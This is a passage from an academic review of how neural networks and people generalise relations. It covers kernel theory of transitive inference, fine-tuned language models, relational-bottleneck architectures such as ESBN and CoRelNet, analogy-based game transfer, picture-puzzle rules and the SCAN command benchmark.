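Why does such a model treat unseen pairs differently from trained ones? No training example is identical to an unseen pair. Each example either shares the pair's first item, shares its second item or shares neither, so the weighted sum splits into one part that depends only on the first item and another that depends only on the second. Because the training data contain every pair in both orders, the two parts turn out to use the same ranks. A trained pair has one more contribution, from its own training example. Cheng and Lippl's theorem makes this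 exact. For items j and k with label y (1 or −1), the output is

- r(j) − r(k) if the pair was not in training;
- m·y + (1 − m)(r(j) − r(k)) if it was.

The weight of the memorised part is m = α/(α + 1/c), where c is the effective regularisation parameter, the c of the penalty rescaled by the similarities. A larger c means a weaker penalty.

Take α = 0.15 and c = 20. Then m = 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75, so three quarters of the output for a trained pair comes from memory. For an order of n items without exceptions, the ranks are

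r(j) = sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)λ) / [sinh((n + 1)λ/2) − sinh((n − 1)λ/2)], where cosh λ = (1 + 1/c)/(1 − α).

With four items, this gives 0.85, 0.24, −0.24 and −0.85. The output for A against B is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90. The table compares this mixture with the two pure codes, both without a penalty.

| Pair | Additive (α = 0) | Lookup (α = 1) | Mixture (α = 0.15, c = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (trained) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
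| B–D (unseen) | 2 | 0 | 1.09 |
| A–D (unseen) | 3 | 0 | 1.69 |

Memory shrinks the ranks without reordering them. For any α below 1, a kernel model trained on an order without exceptions gets every unseen pair right, but its margins become tiny as α approaches 1, which would cause frequent errors in a noisy system.

In the mixture, the gaps between neighbouring ranks are 0.60, 0.49 and 0.60, so the scale stretches at its ends. Singh saw similar stretching in one-layer transformers trained on neighbouring pairs from orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. The items' embeddings lined up in the correct order, with the end items further out than even spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to the end items taking part in only one comparison each, but the proof of even spacing already accounts for that. Cheng and Lippl's formula suggests a better explanation, since in their model the stretching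 comes from the penalty and from memorisation.

### What one exception does

Real orders often have exceptions. In poker, for example, one starting hand can be the favourite against a second, and the second against a third, while the third is the favourite against the first. Cheng and Lippl therefore add one contrary example to the training set. With nine items, A to I, the model learns that each item ranks above the next and also that F ranks above D, so D, E and F form a loop. Ideally, the model memorises the loop and still ranks A, B and C above G, H and I. Logic alone doesn't require this ranking when the relation contains a loop, but Cheng and Lippl checked real poker hands that fit the same pattern and found that the earlier hands were usually favourites against the later ones.

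Their formulas, with α = 0.15 and c = 20 as before, give these ranks:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exception | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.52 | −1.03 |
| With the exception | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.09 | −0.43 | −0.97 |

The ranks within the loop are now reversed. The memorised part corrects for this in the trained pairs, so the output for D against E is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−0.20) = 0.70, which is still correct. The exception also affects items unrelated to it. The margin for C against G, a pair the model never saw, falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

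The ranks run backwards because the model trades off the size of the ranks against how much memory has to correct. If the model gave D, E and F the same rank and spaced the other items in whole-number steps, the ranks would be 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3. Memory would then have little to correct, but the outer ranks would be large and therefore heavily penalised. The ranks with the smallest penalty that still keep the ordered neighbours one step apart are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 for A to D, 0 for E, and 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 for F to I. These would put G above C and leave memory with much more to correct inside the loop. The model's ranks fall between these two sets, and a higher α moves them towards the second because it reduces the penalty for memorising relative to the penalty for ranking.

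It follows from the formulas that, in this nine-item case, C stays above G only while

3α + 2/c < 1.

This requires c to be greater than about 3.6 when α = 0.15 and greater than 20 when α = 0.3. Above α = 1/3, no value of c is enough. When the condition fails, the model systematically gets C against G wrong, which never happens when there is no exception. Comparisons within A, B and C, or within G, H and I, stay correct for any α below 1. A smaller α makes the condition easier to meet, but if α or c is too small, m falls and the backward ranks dominate, so the model gets D against E and E against F wrong although both were in its training data.

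A stronger penalty on the weights therefore makes both problems worse. This is surprising because practitioners use such penalties to stop a model from memorising and help it generalise.

### Fine-tuned language models

Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions on four small language models (1 to 4 billion parameters) from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families. They fine-tuned the models on questions such as whether one team would beat another, using real baseball teams, invented teams and poker hands, with up to 100 random orderings of each kind. They trained either all the weights, a small set of added weights (LoRA), or only the final readout.

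On orders without exceptions, the models generally did better than chance on unseen pairs, although LoRA gave smaller gains. With the sports teams, training all the weights or only the readout also produced the symbolic distance effect. With one exception in the training data, comparisons on the same side of the loop remained reliable, but those across it ranged from good to worse than chance. When the researchers trained only the readout and strengthened the penalty, accuracy on C against G eventually fell below 50 per cent, while accuracy on A against C declined but never fell below chance. Adding more ordered items at the ends did more harm than lengthening the loop, as the theory predicts.

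The readout experiments are weaker evidence because training only a readout on fixed features is almost the same as using the kernel model. Agreement in the fully trained models is more informative, but there the theory predicts only which comparisons are fragile, not how accurate each model will be. The theory also does not explain some results. Changing the number of weights that LoRA adds did not have the same effect as changing the penalty. Most models also learned the true order of poker hands more easily than the reverse order, whereas the theory treats all items as equally unfamiliar.

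### Orders learned in training and orders given in the prompt

In all these experiments the models learned the order by changing their weights. A language model can also read "A is above B, B is above C" in its prompt and answer questions about the order without changing its weights. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases using small transformers with two attention layers. The items were seven images of handwritten characters, and the training questions were always about neighbours in the order.

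When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks stored it in their weights. They beat chance at every distance and were more accurate on more distant pairs. In the other condition, each sequence had a new random order, listed all the neighbouring pairs with their labels, and then gave one of those pairs as the query. These networks became very accurate on neighbours but performed at chance on unseen pairs from the middle of the order. They did better on pairs that included A or G, the two ends of the order, but that requires no transitive inference, because the top item wins every comparison in the prompt and a network can learn that such items always win.

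In the networks that read the order from the prompt, attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) in the second layer had learned to find the queried pair and copy its label. When Geerts and colleagues disabled most of the heads, accuracy depended on how strongly the remaining ones attended to the right label. Like a lookup table, copying works perfectly for neighbours but gives no answer for B against D, because that pair is not in the prompt.

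This difference reflects what the networks tended to learn, not a limit on what they could learn. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs among the training questions, networks of the same design learned to infer them from the prompt. Networks first trained on linear regression, which meant estimating a straight-line relationship from examples in the prompt, also inferred distant pairs, even though they never trained on them. These networks showed the symbolic distance effect and had no copying circuit. The regression training had apparently given them something like an additive code to apply to new items.

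A further test required full-size language models to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. In every model except the smallest, an instruction to imagine the items on a number line helped more than one to imagine a circle. The gap was largest when the stated order conflicted with real sizes, so stored knowledge could not help. This fits the account, although the circle instruction may just have been confusing.

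People also handle the two situations differently. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, taught 40 people an order of seven items and later tested them on that order and on new ones whose neighbouring pairs were shown on screen. Accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the learned order and fell with distance in the new ones. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same reversal between orders they already knew, such as countries by population, and invented ones given in the prompt. The additive theory explains only the rising pattern. The falling pattern suggests that people and models work through the statements step by step, which is closer to the symbolic account. Training partly determines which method a network acquires. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orders of the same items and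 found that the networks memorised when a few orders were very common, reasoned from the prompt when all were equally common, and did both when the frequencies fell between these extremes.

### What the theory leaves out

An order is an unusually easy relation for an additive code. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved that kernel models of this kind cannot generalise from "A is equivalent to B" and "B is equivalent to C" to "A is equivalent to C", although the task looks almost identical. A short calculation shows why. Let A and B belong to one group and D and E to another. For pairs outside the training set, the output is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, so

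output(A, B) + output(D, E) = output(A, E) + output(D, B).

Both outputs on the left should be positive, because the items match, and both on the right should be negative. No values can achieve that. The model can memorise any set of equivalent pairs but cannot extend it correctly. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe this as a limit on kernel learning and give an initial example of another learning mechanism that overcomes it.

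The theory also doesn't cover combining different relations. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that, with three or more components, a model can add up values for any smaller groups of components that occurred together in training. That is enough for some tasks in which one input determines which of two others matters. But a sum has no intermediate step to supply the bridge in a two-hop question, so a proof about B and D gives little reason to expect success on such questions.

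Deep networks also change their internal features during training, whereas a kernel model's features are fixed. Learning features usually improves generalisation, but Lippl and colleagues found that it made transitive inference worse. Their feature-learning networks also kept their hidden-layer weights small, but arrived at a local code that was not transitive. However, *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes trained networks that generalised perfectly and reached several different solutions. Singh's transformers mastered neighbouring pairs almost immediately, became accurate on distant pairs much later, and then got worse again as training continued. A theory of the final, smallest-weight solution cannot explain that sequence.

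The theorem assumes that all items are equally dissimilar, but real words and images are not. Lippl and Stachenfeld used more realistic inputs, training image networks to add the values of two pictures. When the two pictures were closer together, one type of network represented them more as a single unit and underestimated the sums of unseen combinations by a larger amount, as the theory predicts for a more conjunctive code. These results suggest that the split between adding and memorising also applies to larger networks, at least for tasks that a sum can solve. Pretrained language models also contain directions that track rank, but the theory does not specify how a model should use what it has already learned about one set of items when it learns a relation among new ones.

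## Experiments on learning a relation from a few examples and applying it to new objects

People can often apply a relation to new things after only a few examples. A simple laboratory case is stimulus equivalence, which the psychologist Murray Sidman began to study in the early 1970s. On each trial, the learner sees one item and chooses another to go with it. The learner is trained to choose B when shown A, and C when shown B, and is then tested on three untrained choices. Choosing A when shown B requires reversing a trained link, choosing C when shown A requires joining the two links, and choosing A when shown C requires both. In one of Sidman's first studies, a boy with severe learning disabilities could already match spoken words to pictures. After he learned to match the same spoken words to printed ones, he could match the printed words to the pictures without further teaching. People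 with ordinary language skills usually pass such tests, but most other animals have trouble with the reversed links.

Simple associations explain this poorly. Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, point out that a system of one-way associations has to learn A → B and B → A separately, while a system that stores the relation R(A, B) can retrieve either item from the other. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that models that add up a value for each item cannot extend an equivalence to new pairs.

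### Four strings on a square

Stimulus equivalence tests new pairings of familiar items. Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested whether people can carry a whole pattern over to new items, which they called relational schema induction. Each task used four meaningless strings and two shapes. Participants saw a string with a shape and had to predict another string. Nobody told them that the strings lay at the corners of an imaginary square, and that one shape stood for a horizontal move and the other for a vertical one. With a triangle for horizontal moves and a circle for vertical ones, a task could look like this:

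| String shown | With the triangle | With the circle |
|---|---|---|
| PEJ | BIP | SIY |
| BIP | PEJ | JAS |
| SIY | JAS | PEJ |
| JAS | SIY | BIP |

Participants went through all eight combinations in random order and learned the correct answer after each prediction. They repeated this until they completed a round without errors or reached six rounds. Then they started a new task with new strings and shapes but the same underlying square. Each person did four tasks.

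Someone who knows the pattern needs only two informing examples, one for each shape, to work out the other six answers. Suppose the first example is that PEJ with the triangle gives BIP. The triangle must then also turn BIP into PEJ and swap SIY and JAS. If the second is that SIY with the circle gives PEJ, the circle must also turn PEJ into SIY and swap BIP and JAS.

Twelve participants averaged 2.00 errors over the eight predictions in the first round of the fourth task. According to Phillips and Halford, people who ignored the square but noticed some simple regularities, such as that no string leads to itself, would have averaged 3.34. The statistical support is modest, because the result (t(23) = 1.89) reaches the 5 per cent level only in a one-tailed test. The participants also did not use the pattern perfectly. Someone who did, and who knew the four strings in advance, would average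 about 1.2 errors, because some guesses on the two informing examples would be right. Still, the strings and shapes were new and meaningless, so knowledge of what they meant cannot explain the result.

### What a standard network carried over

Phillips and Halford gave the same kind of task to a small feedforward network, in which activity flows only from input to output. It had an input unit for each string and shape, two hidden layers, and an output unit for each string. After the network had learned one task, they simulated new strings by resetting the weights that connected the hidden layers to the input and output units. They kept the weights between the two hidden layers, which might encode knowledge of the square. The network then failed to learn many of the second task's answers, although the weights from the first task would have solved it.

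They therefore made the test much easier. They kept all the weights from the first task except those leaving one string's input unit, retrained those weights on seven of the eight examples, and tested the eighth. When they reset only one of the unit's three weights, the network got the eighth example right in 7 of 10 runs. When they reset all three, it did no better than chance. In four of those runs, it learned all seven training examples and still got the eighth wrong.

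Many settings of the weights fit seven examples, but only some of them also fit the eighth. Learning which corner PEJ occupies as an input also doesn't teach the network to produce PEJ as an output, because the network uses separate weights for inputs and outputs. Phillips and Halford work out that even an ideally constrained network of this kind would need at least four examples of a new task, one for each output unit.

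Their alternative is a tensor network, which stores each example as a tensor product like Smolensky's, but of three vectors: the starting string, the shape and the result. Multiplying the stored tensor by any two of these vectors returns the third. This fits another of Halford's experiments, in which participants who saw the starting string and the result could name the missing shape. To predict the result for BIP and the circle, the network converts BIP to its corner and the circle to "vertical", looks up the corner that lies vertically from BIP's, and converts that corner to JAS.

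The comparison is uneven because the feedforward network had to learn the square, while Phillips and Halford supplied it to the tensor network, along with the inference that JAS must occupy the one remaining corner. The tensor network shows what kind of stored structure would allow transfer after two examples, but not how a network could acquire that structure. Phillips and Halford also accept that the tensor network may simply implement a symbolic system.

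### Equality in ordinary networks

The feedforward network used a separate unit for each string, as Marcus's networks did for each digit or word. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agree with Marcus that such networks cannot extend a relation to new items, but they attribute this to the encoding. If each item is a vector of random numbers, every input unit is active for every item, so training adjusts all the weights.

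The relation in these experiments was equality. A network with one hidden layer can compute it by subtracting the two vectors in both directions, setting negative results to zero and adding up the rest. If Ann is (1, 2) and Beth is (3, 1), the differences are (−2, 1) and (2, −1), and the total is 1 + 2 = 3. Comparing Ann with herself gives 0. The same weights work for any two vectors, including those not in the training data.

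Training also produced solutions that generalised. Geiger and colleagues trained the network on pairs of random vectors labelled "same" or "different", then tested it on vectors that had not appeared in training. It beat chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, learned to continue sequences of the form ABA with new items. Marcus's network had failed at the similar task of completing "a blicket is a". The recurrent network could succeed partly because it output a vector, and the researchers took the closest item as its answer. However, it needed tens of thousands of training examples, while the infants in Marcus's experiment had heard the syllables for only two minutes.

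A harder task uses two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The psychologist David Premack had suggested that this kind of reasoning might be possible only with language. A network with two hidden layers learned the task from scratch, but needed more than 20,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues then took a network trained only on simple equality and applied it to the first pair, to the second pair, and then to the two resulting hidden vectors. It scored above chance without any training on the harder task, and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples.

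Before that extra training, the network did well when one pair matched and the other didn't, but badly when the correct answer was yes. This is probably because the hidden vectors encode more than whether a pair matches. Ann and Beth differ, and so do Carl and Dora, but not in the same way, so a network that compares the two pairs' hidden vectors finds a mismatch. The experiment shows that a network can reuse a learned relation, but the researchers decided by hand that it should apply equality twice and then compare the results. The reported scores come from the best settings in a wide search.

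### Keeping objects away from the rule

Ordinary networks can thus learn equality in a form that applies to new objects, but they need far more data than people do. One way to reduce this is to prevent the part of the network that learns the rule from seeing the objects. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, did this with the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a separate recurrent controller works out the answer. The two interact only through a memory with two columns, one for image vectors and one for labels that the controller generates. For the sequence dog, cat, dog, it works roughly as follows:

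1. The memory starts empty, so the controller receives nothing. It writes a first label, and the memory stores this beside the dog's vector.
2. The network compares the cat's vector with the stored vectors by taking dot products. The dog is the only entry, so the memory returns the first label, but with a low confidence value because the match is poor. The controller writes a second label beside the cat's vector.
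3. The second dog matches the first entry well, so the memory returns the first label with high confidence.

The sequence plane, car, plane would produce the same labels and nearly the same confidence values as a matching sequence of dogs and cats, so whatever the controller learns from dogs and cats also applies to planes and cars.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen tested the ESBN on four tasks with images of 100 written characters. In the same/different task, the network had to say whether two images were the same. In relational match-to-sample, it had to choose the pair that showed the same relation as a sample pair. In the distribution-of-three task, it saw three images in one row and two of them in the next, and had to identify the missing one. In the identity-rules task, it had to complete a row in the same pattern as the row above, such as ABA. In the hardest condition, the training problems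 used only five of the characters (two in the same/different task), and the test problems used only the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent for this condition.

| Task | Chance | Training problems | ESBN | ESBN without normalisation | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 50 | 4 | 100 | 50.1 | 72.3 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 50 | 480 | 95.0 | 51.0 | 79.8 |
| Distribution of three | 25 | 360 | 99.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 |
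| Identity rules | 25 | 8,640 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 67.1 |

The four problems in the top row are all the ordered pairs that can be made from two images, and the network went through them 100 times. On most tasks, it mastered the training problems within 100 to 200 weight updates, while the other networks needed thousands or more. The controller's labels for new images largely matched those it had written in training, so they worked much like variables.

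The memory may not explain all of these results, because every network in the main comparison also used temporal context normalisation. For each number in the image vectors, this step subtracts the average over the images in the problem and divides by their spread. With two images, the result is 0 and 0 where the numbers are equal, and 1 and −1 where they differ, whatever their original values. The step therefore largely separates same from different before the memory is used. This may be why the transformer, too, scored 100 per cent on same/different when it trained on five characters, against 74 per cent without the step. In relational match-to-sample, the researchers normalised each pair separately, which also showed how the images were grouped. Without normalisation, the ESBN stayed at chance on same/different even when it trained on all 100 characters, so the problem there was probably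 a failure to train rather than a failure to generalise. It still did well on new characters in identity rules without the step. In distribution of three without the step, it scored 92 per cent when it trained on 15 characters, but only 62 per cent when it trained on five.

### Passing on only similarities

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, present the ESBN as one case of a general principle. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations between inputs pass from perception to reasoning. If the inputs are x₁, …, x_N, the reasoning part receives only

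R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)}, for all i ≠ j,

where r gives the relation between two inputs. The bottleneck costs nothing if R contains all the information about the correct answer Y that the inputs X contain, or I(R; Y) = I(X; Y). Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A network with a bottleneck has fewer possible rules to choose from, so it should need fewer examples. If the answer depends on what the objects are, however, the bottleneck discards something the network needs.

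In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg and colleagues (2022) built CoRelNet, the simplest design of this kind, to find out which parts of the ESBN matter. It has no memory and no labels. It computes the dot product of every pair of image vectors, arranges the results in a table, and passes the table to a small feedforward network. If we simplify the scores to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the sequences "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" both give the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

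CoRelNet matched or beat the ESBN on the ESBN's own tasks, and did much better on another set called Relational Games. In that set, the test images showed a different family of shapes from the training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new shapes made of six squares.

| Task | Chance | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objects the same? | 50 | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 |
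| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 50 | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| Do colour and shape each match? | 25 | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 |

The two bottleneck networks did badly when colour and shape could match independently. They pass on only one similarity score for each pair of objects, which cannot reliably show which feature matches. The transformer does not have this restriction and did far better.

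Kerg and colleagues also withheld some patterns from training, so that both the objects and the relations among them were new in the test. In one version of relational match-to-sample, CoRelNet trained on triples such as AAA and ABA and was nearly perfect on the untrained patterns ABC and AAB. A similar test used rows of four, with at most two different objects per row in training and exactly three in the test. CoRelNet was again nearly perfect, but its accuracy dropped when the training set also lacked both ABAA and ABAB. Leaving out only one of them did not lower its accuracy. CoRelNet's performance therefore still depended on which patterns were in the training set, even though the objects themselves were hidden from it.

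A plain dot product gives the same result in either order, which works for "same as" but not for "larger than" or "mother of". The Abstractor, a variant of the transformer, transforms the two objects differently before comparing them, so swapping them can change the score. It can also compute several relations at once. According to Webb, Frankland and colleagues, scores of this kind can approximate any relation between two inputs, and the Abstractor learned to sort objects from fewer examples than a standard transformer. But this works only if the inputs contain enough information to determine the relation. Pictures of Ann and Beth may show who is taller but not who is whose mother, so a network still has to learn or look up such facts.

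### Training a network to write out the structure

Vankov and Bowers (2019), in *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization*, kept the network's design but trained it to output a symbolic description of the problem as well as the answer. The description has several slots for symbols and a grid for each position in a relation. To encode "Ann loves Beth", a network might put Beth in slot 2, Ann in slot 3 and "loves" in slot 4. A 1 in row 4, column 3 of the first grid then marks Ann as the one who loves, and a 1 in row 4, column 2 of the second marks Beth as the one she loves. An extra input assigns the symbols to slots at random on each trial, so the network cannot tie a symbol to one slot.

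Vankov and Bowers first tested memory. A recurrent network read three filler–role pairs, such as dog–subject, ate–verb and steak–patient, and then had to recall the filler for one role. Training left out every example that paired one particular filler with one particular role. On these held-out examples, the network recalled the right filler 30 per cent of the time. When they also trained it to produce the symbolic description, its recall rose to 74 per cent, with large differences between runs. It produced the right description 93 per cent of the time.

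In the second test, a network saw three coloured shapes and had to identify the odd one out. Green shapes appeared in training but were never the odd one out, whereas in every test image the odd one out was green. An image-processing network scored 29 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and one pretrained on a large photo collection scored 24 per cent. With the description added to its training, the first network scored 99 per cent. It scored 34 per cent when the description listed the objects' positions but not how they were related.

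This second result is surprising because the description adds no information about the picture. For example, the statement that the middle object differs from the top and bottom ones is just the correct answer in another form. Perhaps producing the answer in randomly chosen slots prevents the network from learning a separate routine for each colour, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Both tests also use familiar objects in new roles, which Hadley would have called strong systematicity, so they don't show that a network can apply a relation to objects it has never seen.

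### From Breakout to Pong

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle left and right to keep a ball in play. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down. People who can play one quickly pick up the other, but standard networks don't. *Relation learning and cross-domain transfer* (2019) cites evidence that a network trained on Pong takes longer to learn Breakout than an untrained one.

In *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) explain such transfer as a kind of analogy. Their model extends an earlier model, DORA. It starts from absolute values, such as the positions of objects, and learns relations such as moreX (further along horizontally) and moreY (further along vertically) by detecting what stays constant whenever one value is larger than another. The model binds fillers to roles through the timing of its units' activity.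 Doumas, Puebla and colleagues also describe this mechanism in *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer*.

*Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) describes how a model transfers relations learned in Breakout to Pong. While playing Breakout, the model learns from rewards (reinforcement learning) which relations between ball and paddle call for which move. In simplified form, one rule might be to increase the paddle's x-coordinate if the ball's x-coordinate is greater than the paddle's. When the model first plays Pong, it tries the available moves at random. It then matches a move in Pong to a move in Breakout that has the same form, but with moreX (a greater x-coordinate) replaced by moreY (a greater y-coordinate). Finally, it copies the condition from the Breakout rule and makes the same replacement, so the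 new rule is to increase the paddle's y-coordinate if the ball's y-coordinate is greater than the paddle's.

In *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, Puebla and Doumas (2022) report that the model learned Breakout and then played Pong without additional training. Transfer from Breakout to Pong is more demanding than recognising a pattern in new pictures, because both the objects and the required movements change. The model could also play Breakout using relations it had learned from still images of simple objects. It learned which relations matter, but it didn't have to learn how to reason by analogy, because the researchers built in the procedures for finding the analogy and completing the rule. Breakout and Pong also suit this method, since swapping horizontal for vertical turns one game's rule into the other's.

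### New rules in picture puzzles

Most of these tests applied a familiar rule to new objects. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, tested new rules with SimplifiedRPM, a set of puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a sample row of three pictures, and the network must choose which of two other rows follows the same rule. A rule applies a relation, such as "constant", to an attribute, such as shape. The networks trained on 35 of the 40 rules. A network might train on "constant number" and a different rule about shape, but not on "constant shape".

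Shang and colleagues trained four networks on 400,000 rows to name the rule that each row followed. For the five held-out rules, they compared each network's vectors for the rows. They counted an answer as correct if the sample's vector was closer to the matching row's vector than to the other row's. All four networks beat chance. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), which applies one shared relational module to different attributes, made the fewest errors. A vision transformer came next, followed by the Wild Relation Network, which compares pictures in pairs, and ResNet-50, a standard image network.

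Mastering a rule in training did not guarantee that its relation would transfer. All four networks recognised the trained arithmetic rules more accurately than the trained logical ones, but three of them did worse on arithmetic than on logic when the rule was new. They had apparently learned to recognise arithmetic with particular attributes but not to apply it to others.

The researchers then gave 130 of the puzzles to 25 people online, each of whom answered 60. People got 27.0 per cent of the puzzles wrong and SCL got 26.8 per cent wrong. The puzzles that were hard for SCL were also hard for people (a rank correlation of 0.62), and people took longer over them (0.90), but these correlations rest on only 13 pairs of rules. The similar error rates don't mean that people and SCL learn equally well, because SCL had seen hundreds of thousands of labelled rows, while the participants received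 no training on the rules. But as Shang and colleagues note, people may have met similar rules in everyday life, so the held-out rules were probably less new to them.

To explain the errors, Shang and colleagues treat all the vectors for one rule as a cloud of points. For a sample that follows rule a, with rule b as the wrong choice, they calculate a signal-to-noise ratio whose main terms are

SNR = (s + b) / √(1/D + o).

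The signal, s, is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the size of cloud a. The bias, b, is positive if cloud b is larger than cloud a and negative if smaller. D is the number of dimensions in which cloud a varies substantially, and o measures how far the two clouds stretch along the line between their centres. The predicted error rate is the area under a standard normal curve beyond the SNR. An SNR of 0 gives 50 per cent errors, an SNR of 1 about 16 per cent, and an SNR of 2 about 2 per cent.

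These predictions closely matched the actual errors of all four networks. The signal explained most of the differences between types of rule. During training, the signal rose as D fell, because the clouds for the held-out rules moved into the few dimensions the network used for the trained rules. The networks thus represented held-out rules largely in terms of the trained ones, which helps when the two sets of rules have enough in common.

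The measure can explain a failure but cannot predict one from the training data alone, because calculating it requires the network's vectors for the held-out rules. Training SCL to increase the SNR for the trained rules gave a 16.2 per cent error rate on held-out rules, not significantly different from ordinary training.

### Do these designs build in the answer?

Critics can object that a network designed to compare objects has been given most of the solution to "same or different". The best evidence for this comes from Kerg and colleagues, who found that the ESBN and CoRelNet still generalised on the basic tasks when the image encoder kept its random starting weights. As long as different images have different vectors, the dot product scores identical images higher. The designers had therefore built in the test for sameness, and the rest of the network only had to learn from the examples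 what to do with the scores. When the researchers let the network transform the two vectors differently before comparing them, it could still have learned the ordinary dot product, but it didn't, and it generalised much less well.

The built-in comparison also has to ignore irrelevant differences. When Kerg and colleagues gave each image a background colour that was irrelevant to the task, a random encoder did poorly because it treats any difference as relevant. Even with a trained encoder, the networks often needed a strong penalty on their image vectors to do well. In everyday life, almost no two views of an object are identical, so much of the difficulty is learning which differences to ignore.

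One reply is that people may start with similar biases. Geiger and colleagues cite studies in which newborns were sensitive to repetition and bees learned to match identical items from a few trials. If brains have a built-in way to detect sameness, a model that has to learn it from nothing is at an unfair disadvantage. The bias need not be symbolic. Geiger and colleagues point out that if success on such tasks proved the use of symbols, we would have to conclude that bees use symbols.

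A model with the right bias should also reproduce human errors and stages of learning. Children learn to hand over one object on request, then two, then three, and at around five they rapidly extend this to larger numbers. Webb, Frankland and colleagues describe an experiment in which only the ESBN showed this pattern. A transformer took about as long to learn each new number as the last, and a standard recurrent network took longer each time. The ESBN had learned to stop counting when the current number matched the requested one, a rule that works for any number. Psychologists still dispute how general children's insight is at that stage.

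Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, compared networks with people and baboons at finding the odd one out among six four-sided figures. People find this easier when the figures are regular, with features such as parallel sides, but baboons do not. A network that learned by computing the similarity between pairs of figures made errors like people's, while a standard image network made errors more like the baboons'. The similarity computation may explain this difference, but the two networks also differed in their encoders and in how they learned, which may have contributed.

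Given this objection, the ESBN and CoRelNet don't show that a general-purpose network discovers relations from a few examples. They do, however, give a clear answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of what would make systematic behaviour the expected outcome, because a controller that never receives the objects cannot treat dogs differently from planes. Supporters of the symbolic account can reply that labels which stay the same whatever they are bound to are variables, and that the ESBN therefore implements a symbolic system. Webb, Sinha and Cohen stress that they built in no symbolic machinery and that the labels emerged in training, but they did build in the separation between controller and objects that made such labels possible.

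People don't separate relations from objects as strictly as these networks do. Phillips and Halford give the well-known example of inferring that p is false from "if p then q" and "not q". Most people draw this conclusion when the sentences are about something concrete, but far fewer do when the content is abstract, although the logical form is the same. A strict bottleneck would remove the information about content that produces this difference. Webb, Frankland and colleagues therefore suggest a graded bottleneck that would let through a controlled amount of information about the objects.

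## Experiments with artificial instructions and sentences

Researchers designed the ESBN and CoRelNet to compare objects. Others have tested whether general-purpose networks, of the kind used for translation, learn reusable rules from thousands of example sentences. The sentences come from small artificial languages, so the researchers know exactly which combinations a network was trained on.

### SCAN

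Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands with the sequences of actions that carry them out. The commands use 13 words and the sequences use six actions. Some of the pairs are:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
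| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The word "after" reverses the order, so "run after walk" gives WALK RUN.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to read a command and then write out its actions. They tried 180 designs, ran each five times, and divided the commands in four ways. The last column gives the best design's average accuracy in per cent.

| Split | Training commands | A test command | Accuracy |
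|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of all commands | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8 |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | turn left twice | 90.3 |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | jump twice | 1.2 |

The contrast between the random split and the other splits showed that a network can handle thousands of new commands that resemble its training commands without having learned a rule that it can apply to a new word. On the random split, one network got about 93 per cent of the new commands right even with only 4 per cent of the commands in training. That result alone would have looked like evidence that the networks had learned the grammar. The other splits use the same language and the same kinds of network,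 and their training commands still show what "twice", "and" and "around" do. A network that had learned to repeat whatever comes before "twice" could therefore have carried out "jump twice".

In the length split, some of the networks' errors came from ending the action sequence at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, but was only 22.8 per cent on the longest commands.

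### Why "turn left" was easier than "jump"

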